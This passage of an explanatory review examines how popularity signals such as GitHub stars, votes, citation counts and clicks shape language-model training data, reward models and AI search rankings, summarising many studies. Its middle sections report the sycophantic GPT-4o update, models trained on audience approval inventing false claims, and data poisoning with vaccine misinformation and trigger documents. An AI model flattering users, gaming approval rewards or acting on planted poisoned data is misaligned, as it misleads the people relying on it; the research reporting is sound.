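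Dolma, which describes an open dataset of three trillion tokens, reports a result that seems, by contrast, to support filtering code by stars. Adding more rules to a basic set of code filters, including one that removed projects with few or no stars, improved both the prediction of code and the benchmark scores. But the added rules also removed files with too few or too many comments, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the rules. Ben Allal and colleagues had found that a filter based on comments gave small gains on its own, so the star rule may have contributed nothing to Dolma's improvement.

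Stars may do less harm when they only decide which of several identical copies of a file to keep, because the choice doesn't change the code in the dataset. Huang and colleagues dropped the 5-star requirement but still used stars in this way, keeping the copy from the project with the most stars.

### What benchmark scores miss

These experiments measured benchmark scores, how well models predicted text, or the output of another classifier. None of them compared how often the resulting models make false claims. A filter could raise benchmark scores and still let in plenty of misinformation about topics the benchmarks don't cover.

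Li and colleagues used an unusually broad set of 53 tasks, some of which test factual knowledge with trivia and exam questions. Only one, with 219 examples, specifically tests whether models can tell popular misconceptions from the truth, and it isn't among the 22 tasks in the core score. If a model dropped from a perfect score on this task to guessing, its average over all 53 would fall by less than two points. Changing the classifier's positive examples moved that average by up to 2.7 points.

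*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* tested more directly whether the GPT-3 filter favoured reliable text, and found that it gave articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores. The filter did favour writing by people from wealthier, more urban and better-educated backgrounds, although these characteristics explained only a small part of the differences in scores. A developer who used it to keep out false news would have excluded some groups of writers more than others and gained little or no accuracy.

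That test applies to one older filter. The DCLM classifier might do better, since explanations that earn upvotes could be more accurate than typical web text, or it might do worse. To find out, researchers would need to run the same kind of comparison on it, using articles from outlets that fact-checkers have rated.

### Repetition as a hidden vote

Every dataset contains one more popularity signal, even if its developers never look at a vote or a link: how often each claim appears. Suppose the training text answers a question with claim A in a share q of cases and with claim B in the rest. If the model gives A a probability of p, its average loss on these answers is:

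loss = −q × log(p) − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so training pushes the model towards those frequencies. If 60% of the text supports answer A, the model learns to give A a probability of about 60%. A chatbot that always chooses the most likely answer will then assert A every time. This amounts to a majority vote among documents, many of which were copied from one another.

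A model can do better than this if the context distinguishes the sources. If A appears mostly in gossip columns and B mostly in medical textbooks, the model can learn to continue each kind of text differently. The wording of a question can then change which answer the model gives.

Developers remove some of the repetition when they delete duplicates. Huang and colleagues found nearly 486 million Python files on GitHub, but only about 30 million remained after they removed copies and near-copies. When they instead removed only duplicate projects, popular files could still appear many times. This left three times as much text, but a model trained on it did worse on two coding benchmarks than one trained on the data with duplicate files removed.

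Quality filters also change how often a claim appears. In an invented example, 900 casual posts repeat a myth and 100 encyclopaedic pages correct it. A filter that keeps 5% of the posts and 40% of the pages leaves 45 copies of the myth and 40 corrections, which lowers the myth's share from 90% to 53%. If the 900 copies of the myth are instead on encyclopaedic pages and the 100 corrections are in casual posts, the same filter leaves 360 copies and five corrections, which raises the myth's share to almost 99%.

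How often a fact appears in the training data affects how accurately language models answer questions about it. In a study by Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, the model BLOOM answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around ten training documents were relevant to the question, and over 55% when around 10,000 were. Models can get rare facts wrong even if all of the training text is true. In 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues argued that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts like birthdays follow no pattern from which the model could infer them.

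TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, is the classic test of how models respond when the popular answer is false. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model at the time, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful. Lin and colleagues' explanation was that larger models are better at imitating human text, including its errors.

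These results probably exaggerated the problem, because Lin and colleagues had tried many of the questions on GPT-3 and dropped most of those it answered correctly. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 43.6% on a multiple-choice version, compared with 29.5% for the company's earlier and larger model, Gopher. Better pretraining could therefore improve truthfulness. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was only slightly better than its predecessor on these questions after pretraining, but improved greatly after further training on human feedback. Developers can therefore train a model not to repeat a popular myth, at least if the myth is well known.

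TruthfulQA is no longer a good measure of this. In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could identify the right answer to nearly 80% of its multiple-choice questions using only the answer choices, because the true answers differ from the false ones in style. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so they may be in newer models' training data.

More recent experiments deliberately add false claims to the training text. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 articles that a language model had written for $5. This increased the amount of harmful content in the trained model's output by 4.8%. The effect was modest, but it occurred even though the training data also contained ordinary text about vaccines, whereas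 the trigger phrase in the experiment with 250 poisoned documents was rare in other text. The corrupted models did as well as the uncorrupted ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the change.

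## Votes, engagement and citation counts as training rewards

Popularity signals have a more direct effect after pretraining, when developers train a model further on judgements of what it writes. A reward based on votes pushes the model to write whatever people vote for, whereas a vote-based filter only changes which text it learns from.

### From a count to a reward

The usual method starts with pairs of items, such as two answers to the same question, and labels the item with the higher count as the better one. A reward model then learns to give each item a score, r. Its loss on a pair is:

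loss = −log(σ(r_better − r_worse)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The σ term is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labelled winner, so the loss is small when the winner scores much higher than the loser.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained a reward model first on forum votes and then on a smaller set of human judgements. They scored each Stack Exchange answer by taking the base-2 logarithm of one plus its number of upvotes, rounding the result, and adding 1 if the asker had accepted the answer. An accepted answer with 30 upvotes therefore scores 5 + 1 = 6 and an unaccepted one with 12 upvotes scores 4, so the accepted answer is treated as the better one.

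If the reward model at first scores the accepted answer 0.2 and the other 0.7, it gives the accepted answer a probability of σ(−0.5), or 38%, of being preferred, and its loss is 0.97. Training raises the accepted answer's score and lowers the other's. At 1.2 and 0.2, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. The calculation is the same if the accepted answer contains a mistake that no voter noticed.

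Developers then train a second model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best policy under this trade-off multiplies the original odds between answers A and B by:

e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Training on votes can turn a small preference into a near-certainty. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. The reward model fits these votes best if it scores the wrong answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Optimizing a language model against these scores with a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that used to give the two answers equally often would now give the wrong one 98% of the time.

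The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, released in 2023, contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, each pair replying to the same post. The preferred comment in each pair has the higher score even though it was posted later, so its lead can't be due to having been visible for longer. But a lucky early vote could still have put it ahead.

### A judge trained on citations

Tong and colleagues applied the same idea to science, with citations in place of votes. The citation counts in each matched pair of papers differ by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 18 and 10 citations qualifies, but one with 120 and 100 doesn't. About 83% of the pairs come from physics.

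Their judge is a language model that reads the two titles and abstracts, reasons about them, and picks the paper it predicts has more citations. Training uses a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, rather than the pairwise loss above. The model makes several attempts at each pair, and training makes the reasoning behind the better attempts more likely.

The test showed the judges 1,000 new pairs, each in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the judge chose the more-cited paper both times. Random guessing would score 25%. The best judge, built on a model with 30 billion parameters, improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly ahead of OpenAI's much more general GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. The test pairs had wider citation gaps than the training pairs (at least 32 citations and 50%), so accuracy on closer pairs would probably be lower.

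Training also improved the judge's predictions on other data. Its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the training period. It also got better at predicting which papers had attracted more attention online and which submissions to a machine-learning conference had received higher review scores. When both papers in a pair came from the same computer scientist and the same quarter of a year, training still raised accuracy by roughly ten percentage points, so the judge wasn't just relying on famous authors or institutions.

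A second model learned to propose research ideas. Given a recent highly cited paper, it wrote several follow-up ideas, and a smaller judge model trained on citation data compared every idea with every other. An idea's reward was the share of these comparisons it won. A panel of three other language models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter version to the same model before this training in 81.5% of cases.

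Much of that improvement didn't depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues used the same small judge without its citation training, the idea generator it trained still beat the untrained version 73.0% of the time. The citation training therefore added 8.5 percentage points to the win rate. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the win rates measure only other language models' predictions of which ideas would have more impact.

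### What the judge can know about truth

In an example from Tong and colleagues, the judge correctly chose a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data. Its rationale was that optimization algorithms stay useful for longer, while methods of producing data change quickly. This is a sensible forecast, but the judge would have given the same rationale if the algorithm's reported results had been wrong. Titles and abstracts rarely contain enough information to detect a faulty experiment.

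A perfect predictor of citations would be only as informative about truth as the citations themselves. Suppose that in pairs of one sound and one unsound paper, the sound paper has more citations 52% of the time. A perfect predictor of citations would then pick the sound paper in 52% of pairs. A predictor that is right about citations 83% of the time, with errors unrelated to soundness, would pick it in 0.83 × 52% + 0.17 × 48%, or about 51%, of pairs. If the unsound paper usually had more citations, a more accurate predictor of citations would pick the unsound paper more often.

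The real percentage is unknown for most papers in this dataset because studies comparing citations with replication mainly cover the social sciences. Citations could be a better guide in physics and computer science if authors there often build directly on earlier work, as in systems biology, but these experiments don't test that.

Tong and colleagues set out to predict impact, which they define as the total number of citations a paper can be expected to receive. They instruct the judge only to say which paper has the higher citation count. They also call citations an imperfect form of feedback and recommend using systems like theirs to assist human judgement. Predicting impact is also useful. A researcher with time for only ten of this week's 500 new papers may reasonably start with those that others will soon discuss, and check their claims while reading.

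However, they go further in places, interpreting the judge's success in new fields as evidence of "shared patterns of scientific value". The retracted paper on vaccines and autism has high potential impact by their definition.

### Rating papers by their future citations

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, trained a model to review machine-learning papers and rate them from 1 to 10. It first learned from 16,861 papers with their human reviews. In a second stage, its reward depended on how close its rating came to a target based on the paper's later citations, c:

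target = the smaller of 10 and c/5

reward = 10 − 1.8 × |rating − target|

For example, a paper with 30 citations has a target of 6, so a rating of 7 earns 8.2 and a rating of 4 earns 6.4. A rating of at least 7 on a paper with more than 150 citations earns the model 4 extra points. The rating is the only part of the review that affects the reward, so a careless review would earn as much as a careful one with the same rating.

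The test used papers that a conference had rejected but that later appeared elsewhere. Among the 1,000 most-cited of these, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). The correlation was 0.681 before the citation training and 0.492 for the original human reviewers. On all 2,365 papers, the model's correlation was 0.612. This is a better estimate of how it would do in practice, because nobody can pick out the most-cited papers in advance.

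The comparison with human reviewers is somewhat unfair, since conferences ask reviewers to judge whether a paper is good enough to accept, not to predict its citation count. A simple formula based on the topic, year, venue, authors and abstract also beat the reviewers, scoring 0.53.

Rasool and colleagues worried that the model might have learned which topics are popular, so they replaced each citation count with the paper's rank among papers from the same area and year. The correlation for the top 1,000 fell from 0.776 to 0.729, still well above the reviewers' 0.461, so differences in popularity between broad areas explain little of the result. But "NLP and language models" is one of only five areas, and a fashionable topic within it would still have an advantage.

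Removing the body of the paper, or the authors' names, changed the correlation by less than 0.04. The model can therefore predict citations about as well without the methods and results, which a reader would need to judge whether the claims are sound. In a small blinded study of 40 reviews, the model's reviews scored 3.92 for factual accuracy before the citation training and 3.84 after it.

The model would also be of limited use for finding overlooked papers. Of the rejected papers that later got at least 29 citations, it rated only 9.5% at 7 or higher, although human reviewers did so for just 1.4%. In a separate set of 91 rejected papers, 20 counted as high-impact for their area and year. The model's nine top-rated papers included two of these, about the average for nine papers chosen at random, but the numbers are too small to show much either way.

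Like Tong and colleagues, Rasool and colleagues claim to predict citations, not rigour or novelty. They offer the score as an optional aid for editors and warn against using it to accept or reject papers. Authors could rewrite titles and abstracts to raise their scores, and papers with low scores might get less attention and therefore fewer citations, making the prediction self-fulfilling.

### Researchers who disagree with the average

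A reward based on total citations also hides disagreement about which research is worthwhile. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seven researchers in quantum algorithms chose between pairs of research proposals. Two of them saw the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five. A single ranking can agree with only one of the two on each of those five pairs, so it can match at most 15 of their 20 choices.

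Fan and colleagues built a model of general taste and then adapted it to each researcher using 15 of that person's choices. They tested it on ten further pairs per researcher, using a score that gives more weight to confident choices. Adaptation raised the average score from 0.680 to 0.693, roughly equivalent to one extra correct prediction out of 70. For the two researchers who disagreed, adaptation raised the number of correct predictions from four to eight for one and lowered it from seven to six for the other.

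The small average gain suggests that general taste is a good starting point, but the general model learned from labels produced by three language models, not from a vote among scientists. Those models were given each proposal along with later evidence, including citations. The disagreements are also about what is worth studying, so two researchers can disagree without either being wrong about any fact.

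### Training on users' approval

Chatbot developers can collect approval much faster than citations, because users rate answers as they read them. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it on April 28. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, as well as flattering people.

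The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had concluded in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's tests before the release also relied partly on user approval, which is a poor way to detect sycophancy in a model that has learned to please users. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results from users.

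OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and published no figures on how much each change contributed. The case therefore doesn't show that thumbs ratings alone caused the sycophancy. The ratings do contain information, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. How much they reveal about accuracy depends on what the user can check. Someone who asks whether to quit a job, for example, will rate the answer long before finding out if the advice was good.

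OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before future releases and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, but users have more time to discover mistakes before they give it.

### Models trained to win audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when winning over an audience is the only goal. They used two small open models, 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and Llama, on three tasks: selling a product, campaigning for a candidate and posting about a news story. For each task, a model wrote two messages from the same product description, biography or article. Another language model simulated 20 people with different personalities, each of whom chose the message they preferred. El and Zou trained the writing model on the message the majority chose and, in one version, also trained it to predict the audience's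 comments.

The table gives the results for the version that used comments. The win rate is measured against the untrained model, so 50% would mean no improvement. A separate model, GPT-4o, compared the messages with the original text and flagged false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
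| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material not listed in the product description. In a post about a bombing, it changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

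These effects vary widely in size. Qwen's false social media posts nearly tripled, rising by about 32 in a test of 1,024 articles. Llama's increase in sales was about three messages, which could easily be chance, and its false social media posts became less common. The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* makes the pattern look more consistent than it is, because for sales and elections it pairs a gain in popularity from one training run with a rise in harmful content from another.

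The simulated audience saw only the two messages, not the product description or article behind them, so it could not penalize invented details and could reward those that made a message more vivid. When El and Zou showed pairs of sales pitches to people, the people also preferred the trained Llama model's version, in 520 of 925 cases (56%). Real buyers sometimes return a product that isn't what the seller promised, but a reward based on clicks or immediate choices would have the same weakness as the simulation.

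### Votes for answers with more citations

If users prefer answers that cite more sources, a reward based on their votes can favor answers simply for having more citations. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined whether users have this preference in *Search Arena*, using a public website where people put a question to two anonymous AI search systems and vote for the better answer. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 models over seven weeks.

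In a fitted model of the same form as the pairwise loss, the number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209 per standard deviation. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, the one with one standard deviation more citations would win about 55% of the time. Length had a stronger effect, with a coefficient of 0.334.

For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the sentence it was attached to. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, which correspond to win rates of 57.1% and 56.8%, so users favored the two almost equally. The study is correlational, and something else about answers with many citations could have attracted the votes. But a reward model trained on these votes would probably learn the same association. A model trained against it could gain almost as much by citing an irrelevant source as by citing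 a relevant one, which is usually harder to find.

Experts may vote differently. *SciArena* (2025), which collects researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions, found that they clearly preferred relevant citations that support the text. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of its comparisons, controlling for the answers' length and content. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while a more even spread over different sources raised its chance by 1.8 points. In both studies the effects are small, and the voters could look up the cited papers.

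Even so, expertise may not be enough. In the literature reviews that *OmniScientist* (2025) describes, answers with more citations consistently scored higher, even if they discussed each source only briefly, and they often beat answers that cited fewer but more important works.

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human voters, which changes the bias but may not remove it. Hou and colleagues gave four such judges the same pairs of answers. All four favoured a wider spread of sources more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points. They differed in how they weighed the number of citations, and the only one built specifically as a reward model penalized answers by 12.8 points for having one standard deviation more citations. None of the four could open the cited papers, so they could not check whether the sources supported the text.

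## How search and literature tools rank sources

An AI system that names sources in its answers usually has to find them first, so popularity signals can influence which documents it reads to answer a question, even if those signals played no part in its training.

### From a question to a few cited sources

A retrieval system usually rewrites the question as search queries, fetches matching documents, ranks them more carefully, and passes the best ones to a language model, which cites some of them. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, observed this process by sending 651 questions about home internet service to a small OpenAI model with web search. For each question, the model wrote about four queries, consulted 26 pages on average and cited three.

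Popularity can affect a search as early as when the model writes its queries. The model kept only 43% of the words in a question, and it added a brand the user hadn't mentioned to 28% of its queries. It wrote a brand into its queries in 67% of cases when it would have recommended that brand without searching, compared with 11% when it would not have. A model is more likely to recall brands that appear often in its training text, so that repetition can affect what it later searches for.

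To fetch documents, many systems use embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of the match between a question q and a passage p is:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. A question at (3, 4) has a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 to a passage at (4, 3) and 15/25 = 0.6 to one at (5, 0). The clinic's page claiming that herbal tea shortens colds and a page denying it would both be close to a question about tea and colds, because they cover the same subject.

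In the third step, a reranker reads the question and each passage together, which is slower but more accurate. It also scores relevance, not truth. Developers can add citations to this score:

score = relevance + w × log₁₀(1 + citations)

Suppose a search tool scores each paper as relevance + w × log10(citations + 1), where w is the weight given to citations. Paper A has a relevance of 0.80 and 9 citations, while paper B has a relevance of 0.70 and 999 citations. If w is 0, A ranks first. If w is 0.1, A scores 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90 and B scores 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.00, so B ranks first, as it does for any w above 0.05. If the system then passes only the top paper to the model, the model never receives A, even if A reports an error in B.

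Citation counts affect the ranking in this formula most when papers are about equally relevant. If thousands of papers fit a vague question equally well, citation counts will determine their order even if they have a tiny weight. A system can also use citation counts without a formula, for example by fetching only the most-cited papers on a topic or by showing the model each paper's count.

### Citation counts in scholarly search

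Google has long said that Google Scholar ranks articles by their text, author, place of publication and citations, without giving the weights. Beel and Gipp (2009), in *Google Scholar's Ranking Algorithm*, tried to infer the role of citations from 1,364,757 search results collected in November 2008. In full-text searches, articles with more than 1,000 citations made up 0.8% of all results but 16.7% of first-place results. Articles with no citations made up 23.3% of all results and 10.8% of first-place results.

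Beel and Gipp concluded that citation count was the most heavily weighted factor. But their data show only a correlation, and some highly cited articles may have ranked first because they were standard works on the topic. The pattern was usually visible in searches for single words but absent from most searches for two or three randomly combined words. A formula like the one above could produce this difference, since many articles match the word "physics" about equally well. The study is 17 years old and doesn't show how much weight Google gives citations today.

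Google Scholar Labs, which Google (2025) introduced on 18 November 2025, uses AI to answer detailed research questions. It identifies the topics and relationships in a question, searches Google Scholar for them, and explains how each paper it selects addresses the question. A Google spokesperson told The Verge that the tool does not sort or limit results by citation count or journal impact factor. But its ranking does consider how often and how recently other work has cited a paper, along with the paper's text, authors and place of publication, so a paper with few citations isn't excluded but may rank lower.

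A low rank can have the same effect as exclusion. In *Scholar Labs Early Review*, the librarian Aaron Tay describes testing Google's Scholar Labs for a day. The tool ran several queries for each question (11 in one case), then evaluated the results one by one. It appeared to stop after finding 50 relevant papers or evaluating 300 results, though Tay inferred these limits from the tool's display and Google may have changed them since. If citations help determine the initial order, they can push a relevant paper so far down that the tool never evaluates it.

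Developers of other tools have published more about how their rankings use citations. Semantic Scholar is a free index run by the Allen Institute for AI. In 2020 its researcher Sergey Feldman described a reranker trained on users' clicks that took into account papers' citation counts and age. The commercial search engine Consensus lists a paper's citation count and journal among its ranking factors.

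*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) uses citation counts twice, first to find papers and then to rank passages. The system searches a collection of 45 million papers for the 100 passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. It also writes keywords for the question, takes the ten most-cited matching papers for each keyword from Semantic Scholar, and adds results from a web search. After a reranker scores the passages for relevance, the system adds a normalized citation count to the scores, much as in the formula above. The embedding search can still find a new paper with no citations, but that paper starts at a disadvantage in the final ranking.

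PaperQA2, which Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) present in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, uses a language model to summarize each passage and score its relevance. The system gives the model the source's citation count and journal at this step. No formula sets their weight, so their influence depends on how the model uses them.

PaperQA2 also follows citations to and from relevant papers to find others, which significantly increased how often it found the paper it needed. This step uses citations to find papers rather than to judge them, so a single citation from a relevant paper can lead the system to an obscure one.

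Skarlinski and colleagues tested the system on 248 questions about details in the body of recent papers. When it gave an answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for people with graduate training in biology or a related science. An answer counted as right if it matched what the source paper reported, so the test measures how well a system finds and reads papers. A system that accurately repeated false findings could get a perfect score.

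Adding citation counts to a ranking may not even improve its relevance. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) tested this by predicting which papers a review article cites. Combining a similarity ranking with citation counts generally made the system find fewer of the right papers at every weight tried, even though the task was itself to predict citations. The paper's explanation is that reviews cite work that fits their subject, so a high citation count adds little when comparing papers on the same subject. Readers who want an introduction to a field might still prefer the well-known papers.

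These tools also return less famous work. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examined 262 references that Asta, another tool from the Allen Institute, gave for ten queries. Many were recent, and a substantial number were highly cited. Ten queries are too few to tell how much citations affected the selection.

### Clicks in web search

Web search engines can also count clicks. In *United States v. Google*, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His ruling describes Navboost, a part of Google's ranking system that records which results people clicked for each query. Navboost used 13 months of data, an amount that Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect.

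Google explained this approach in a 2016 internal presentation that became evidence in the case. Its software could barely understand documents at the time, so it watched how people reacted to them. Language models have since made software much better at reading, but Navboost was still in use when the case went to trial in 2023.

A click is more informative if the search engine also records whether the user soon comes back to the results, since a quick return suggests that the page disappointed them. But someone who finds a clear, confidently worded answer has no reason to come back, even if the answer is wrong. Clicks also depend heavily on the order of the results. Beel and Gipp mention a study of web search in which about 42% of clicks went to the first result.

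Links still play a part. According to interview notes filed in the case, the Google engineer HJ Kim said PageRank measured how far a page was from a known good source, and that Google used it in its quality score. This resembles TrustRank, which starts from hand-picked seed pages, more than the original PageRank.

Click data can also affect AI answers. Mehta's September 2025 remedies ruling describes FastSearch, a system that supplies web pages to Google's Gemini models. It relies on a ranking model that Google trained on queries, clicks and human raters' scores. FastSearch retrieves fewer documents than ordinary Google search and returns lower-quality results. Gemini may therefore cite pages that differ from Google's ordinary results, even though both systems use clicks.

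### How popular the cited sites are

Several audits have compared the sites that AI search engines cite with those in ordinary search results. They usually measure popularity by Tranco rank, a public ranking of web domains by traffic, where a lower number means more visits. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) compared Google and five AI systems on 4,706 queries. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye et al., 2025) compared Google, Bing and six AI search engines on 55,936 queries.

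| System | Median rank, Kirsten and colleagues | Median rank, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Google, ordinary results | 2,352 | 746 |
| Bing, ordinary results | – | 2,412 |
| GPT-4o with optional search | 1,124 | – |
| ChatGPT | – | 713 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 5,647 | 1,362 |
| Google AI Mode | – | 1,809 |
| Grok | – | 2,507 |
| Gemini | – | 3,805 |
| Copilot | – | 3,912 |

The two figures for Google differ by a factor of three, probably because the studies used different questions, so only figures in the same column can safely be compared. In both columns, the OpenAI system cites more heavily visited sites than Google does, and the other AI systems cite less visited ones. The results also depend on the baseline, since ChatGPT, Perplexity and AI Mode all cite more heavily visited sites than Bing does.

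The median of 1,124 for GPT-4o needs particular care because the system could answer without searching, and for most queries it cited nothing. The median also leaves out sites beyond the million most visited, which supplied 19% of GPT-4o's sources but only 11% of Google's. Including them would raise both medians, but GPT-4o's would move further up its own distribution. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries about two months later, the popularity of the sites cited by the two GPT-4o systems they tested had shifted considerably.

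*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared three Google products on 7,439 queries for which all three returned sources. The 1,000 most visited domains supplied 37.8% of the sources in ordinary results, 36.5% in AI Overviews (the summaries above the results) and 27.9% in Gemini's answers. The gap was wider for the source listed first, which came from one of these domains for 52.7% of queries in ordinary results, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini.

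Both AI products were also significantly less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational sites. However, Gemini cited less visited sites partly because some popular publishers had opted out. Grossman and colleagues list 21 that it never cited, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, all of which had used a Google setting to keep their content out of Gemini. Such opt-outs can make an AI system's sources less popular, and perhaps less reliable, without any change in how the system ranks pages.

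An AI search engine can cite many little-known sites and still rely heavily on a few large ones. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, collected the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited for 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of the citations, while 59.1% of the domains received only one each. The Gini index, which is 0 if all domains get equal shares and approaches 1 if a single domain gets everything, was 0.68. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not compare these tools with ordinary search engines, but Zhang and colleagues found that citations in all six AI engines they studied were somewhat less concentrated than results in Google and Bing.

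### How much depends on retrieval

If an AI search engine rarely cites a page, its search may not have found the page, or the model may have read it but cited others. Chen and Koudas tried to separate these possibilities. They collected answers to their questions every day for 90 days, then sent the same questions again through an interface that showed which pages ChatGPT's search returned. All 22,315 pages cited in the repeated runs came from the search. The model cited 43.8% of the pages its search ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

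They then compared pages from the same website, so that the site's reputation couldn't explain the differences. How often the search returned a page, and how often it ranked the page in the top five, accounted for 32% of the variation in citations. Properties of the page, such as its length, headings and similarity to the questions, accounted for 2.8%.

Chen and Koudas write that most of the variation they observed arises in retrieval. Their data directly support a share of 32%, though the true share may be higher, because the repeated runs came mostly after the 90-day collection period and search results change from week to week. Those runs explained 42% of the variation in the last days of collection but only 14% in the first two weeks. In a second, smaller set of questions about business software, retrieval explained 30% and page properties 10%, a difference that was not significant.

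Popularity appears to matter in retrieval, at least for one engine. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of websites linking to a page was associated with 33.7% more citations from Gemini but only 3.7% more from ChatGPT. Among pages that ChatGPT had already retrieved, links made no significant difference to citations. The links were counted after the citations, so some pages may have gained links because AI systems cited them.

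In Chen and Koudas's study, a high rank in ordinary search didn't help much. Of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries. This is hard to reconcile with the marketing agency's figures that Burns relays, in which the page ranked first on Google has nearly an even chance of appearing in an AI answer. The study covers small models and commercial questions, so its figure may not apply to every product. Google's AI Overviews overlap far more with its ordinary results. Kirsten and colleagues found that 47% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were also in Google's top ten.

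### Less popular sites and reliability

A less visited site isn't necessarily less accurate. Tranco ranks whole domains, so a university department's own domain may rank far below Facebook, where anyone can post. In December 2025, an AI Overview named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that hadn't taken place yet. Grossman and colleagues found that only one of the several sources the Overview cited supported this, and it was a satirical Facebook post. Judged by its domain's Tranco rank, that post would count as one of the most popular sources on the web.

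Two of the audits also used credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of the US Congress, and the runner-up in each member's last election, was known for. Of the rated sources in ordinary search results, 10.6% had medium or low credibility, compared with 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini's answers. Very few were in the lowest category (0.2%, 0.5% and 0.6%, respectively).

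For Gemini, this means about four more questionable sources per hundred rated ones, while the difference for AI Overviews is less than one. But only about half of the sources were rated, and the unrated ones could be better or worse. Gemini also cited Fandom, a host for fan-written encyclopedias, and Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, more often than ordinary search did. In these answers, less popular sources were somewhat less credible, though the study doesn't show that lower popularity was the reason.

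Zhang and colleagues found no pattern across engines linking the popularity of cited sites to credibility. ChatGPT cited the most visited sites but scored below Google for credibility. Copilot cited the least visited sites and scored between Google and Bing, which scored highest.

However, these averages depend heavily on a few domains. Wikipedia, which Media Bias/Fact Check places just below the middle of its scale, made up 32% of rated citations. Much of Bing's high score came from links to bing.com, which made up 28% of its rated sources. An engine could therefore raise its score by citing itself more often, without giving readers better evidence.

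Allaham and Diakopoulos also examined whether AI had written the cited pages. A detection program classified about 16% of the pages they could retrieve as AI-generated, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. About 97% of the flagged pages were outside the 25 most-cited domains. The program missed 31% of articles in a test on sites known for publishing AI-generated text, so the true share may be higher.

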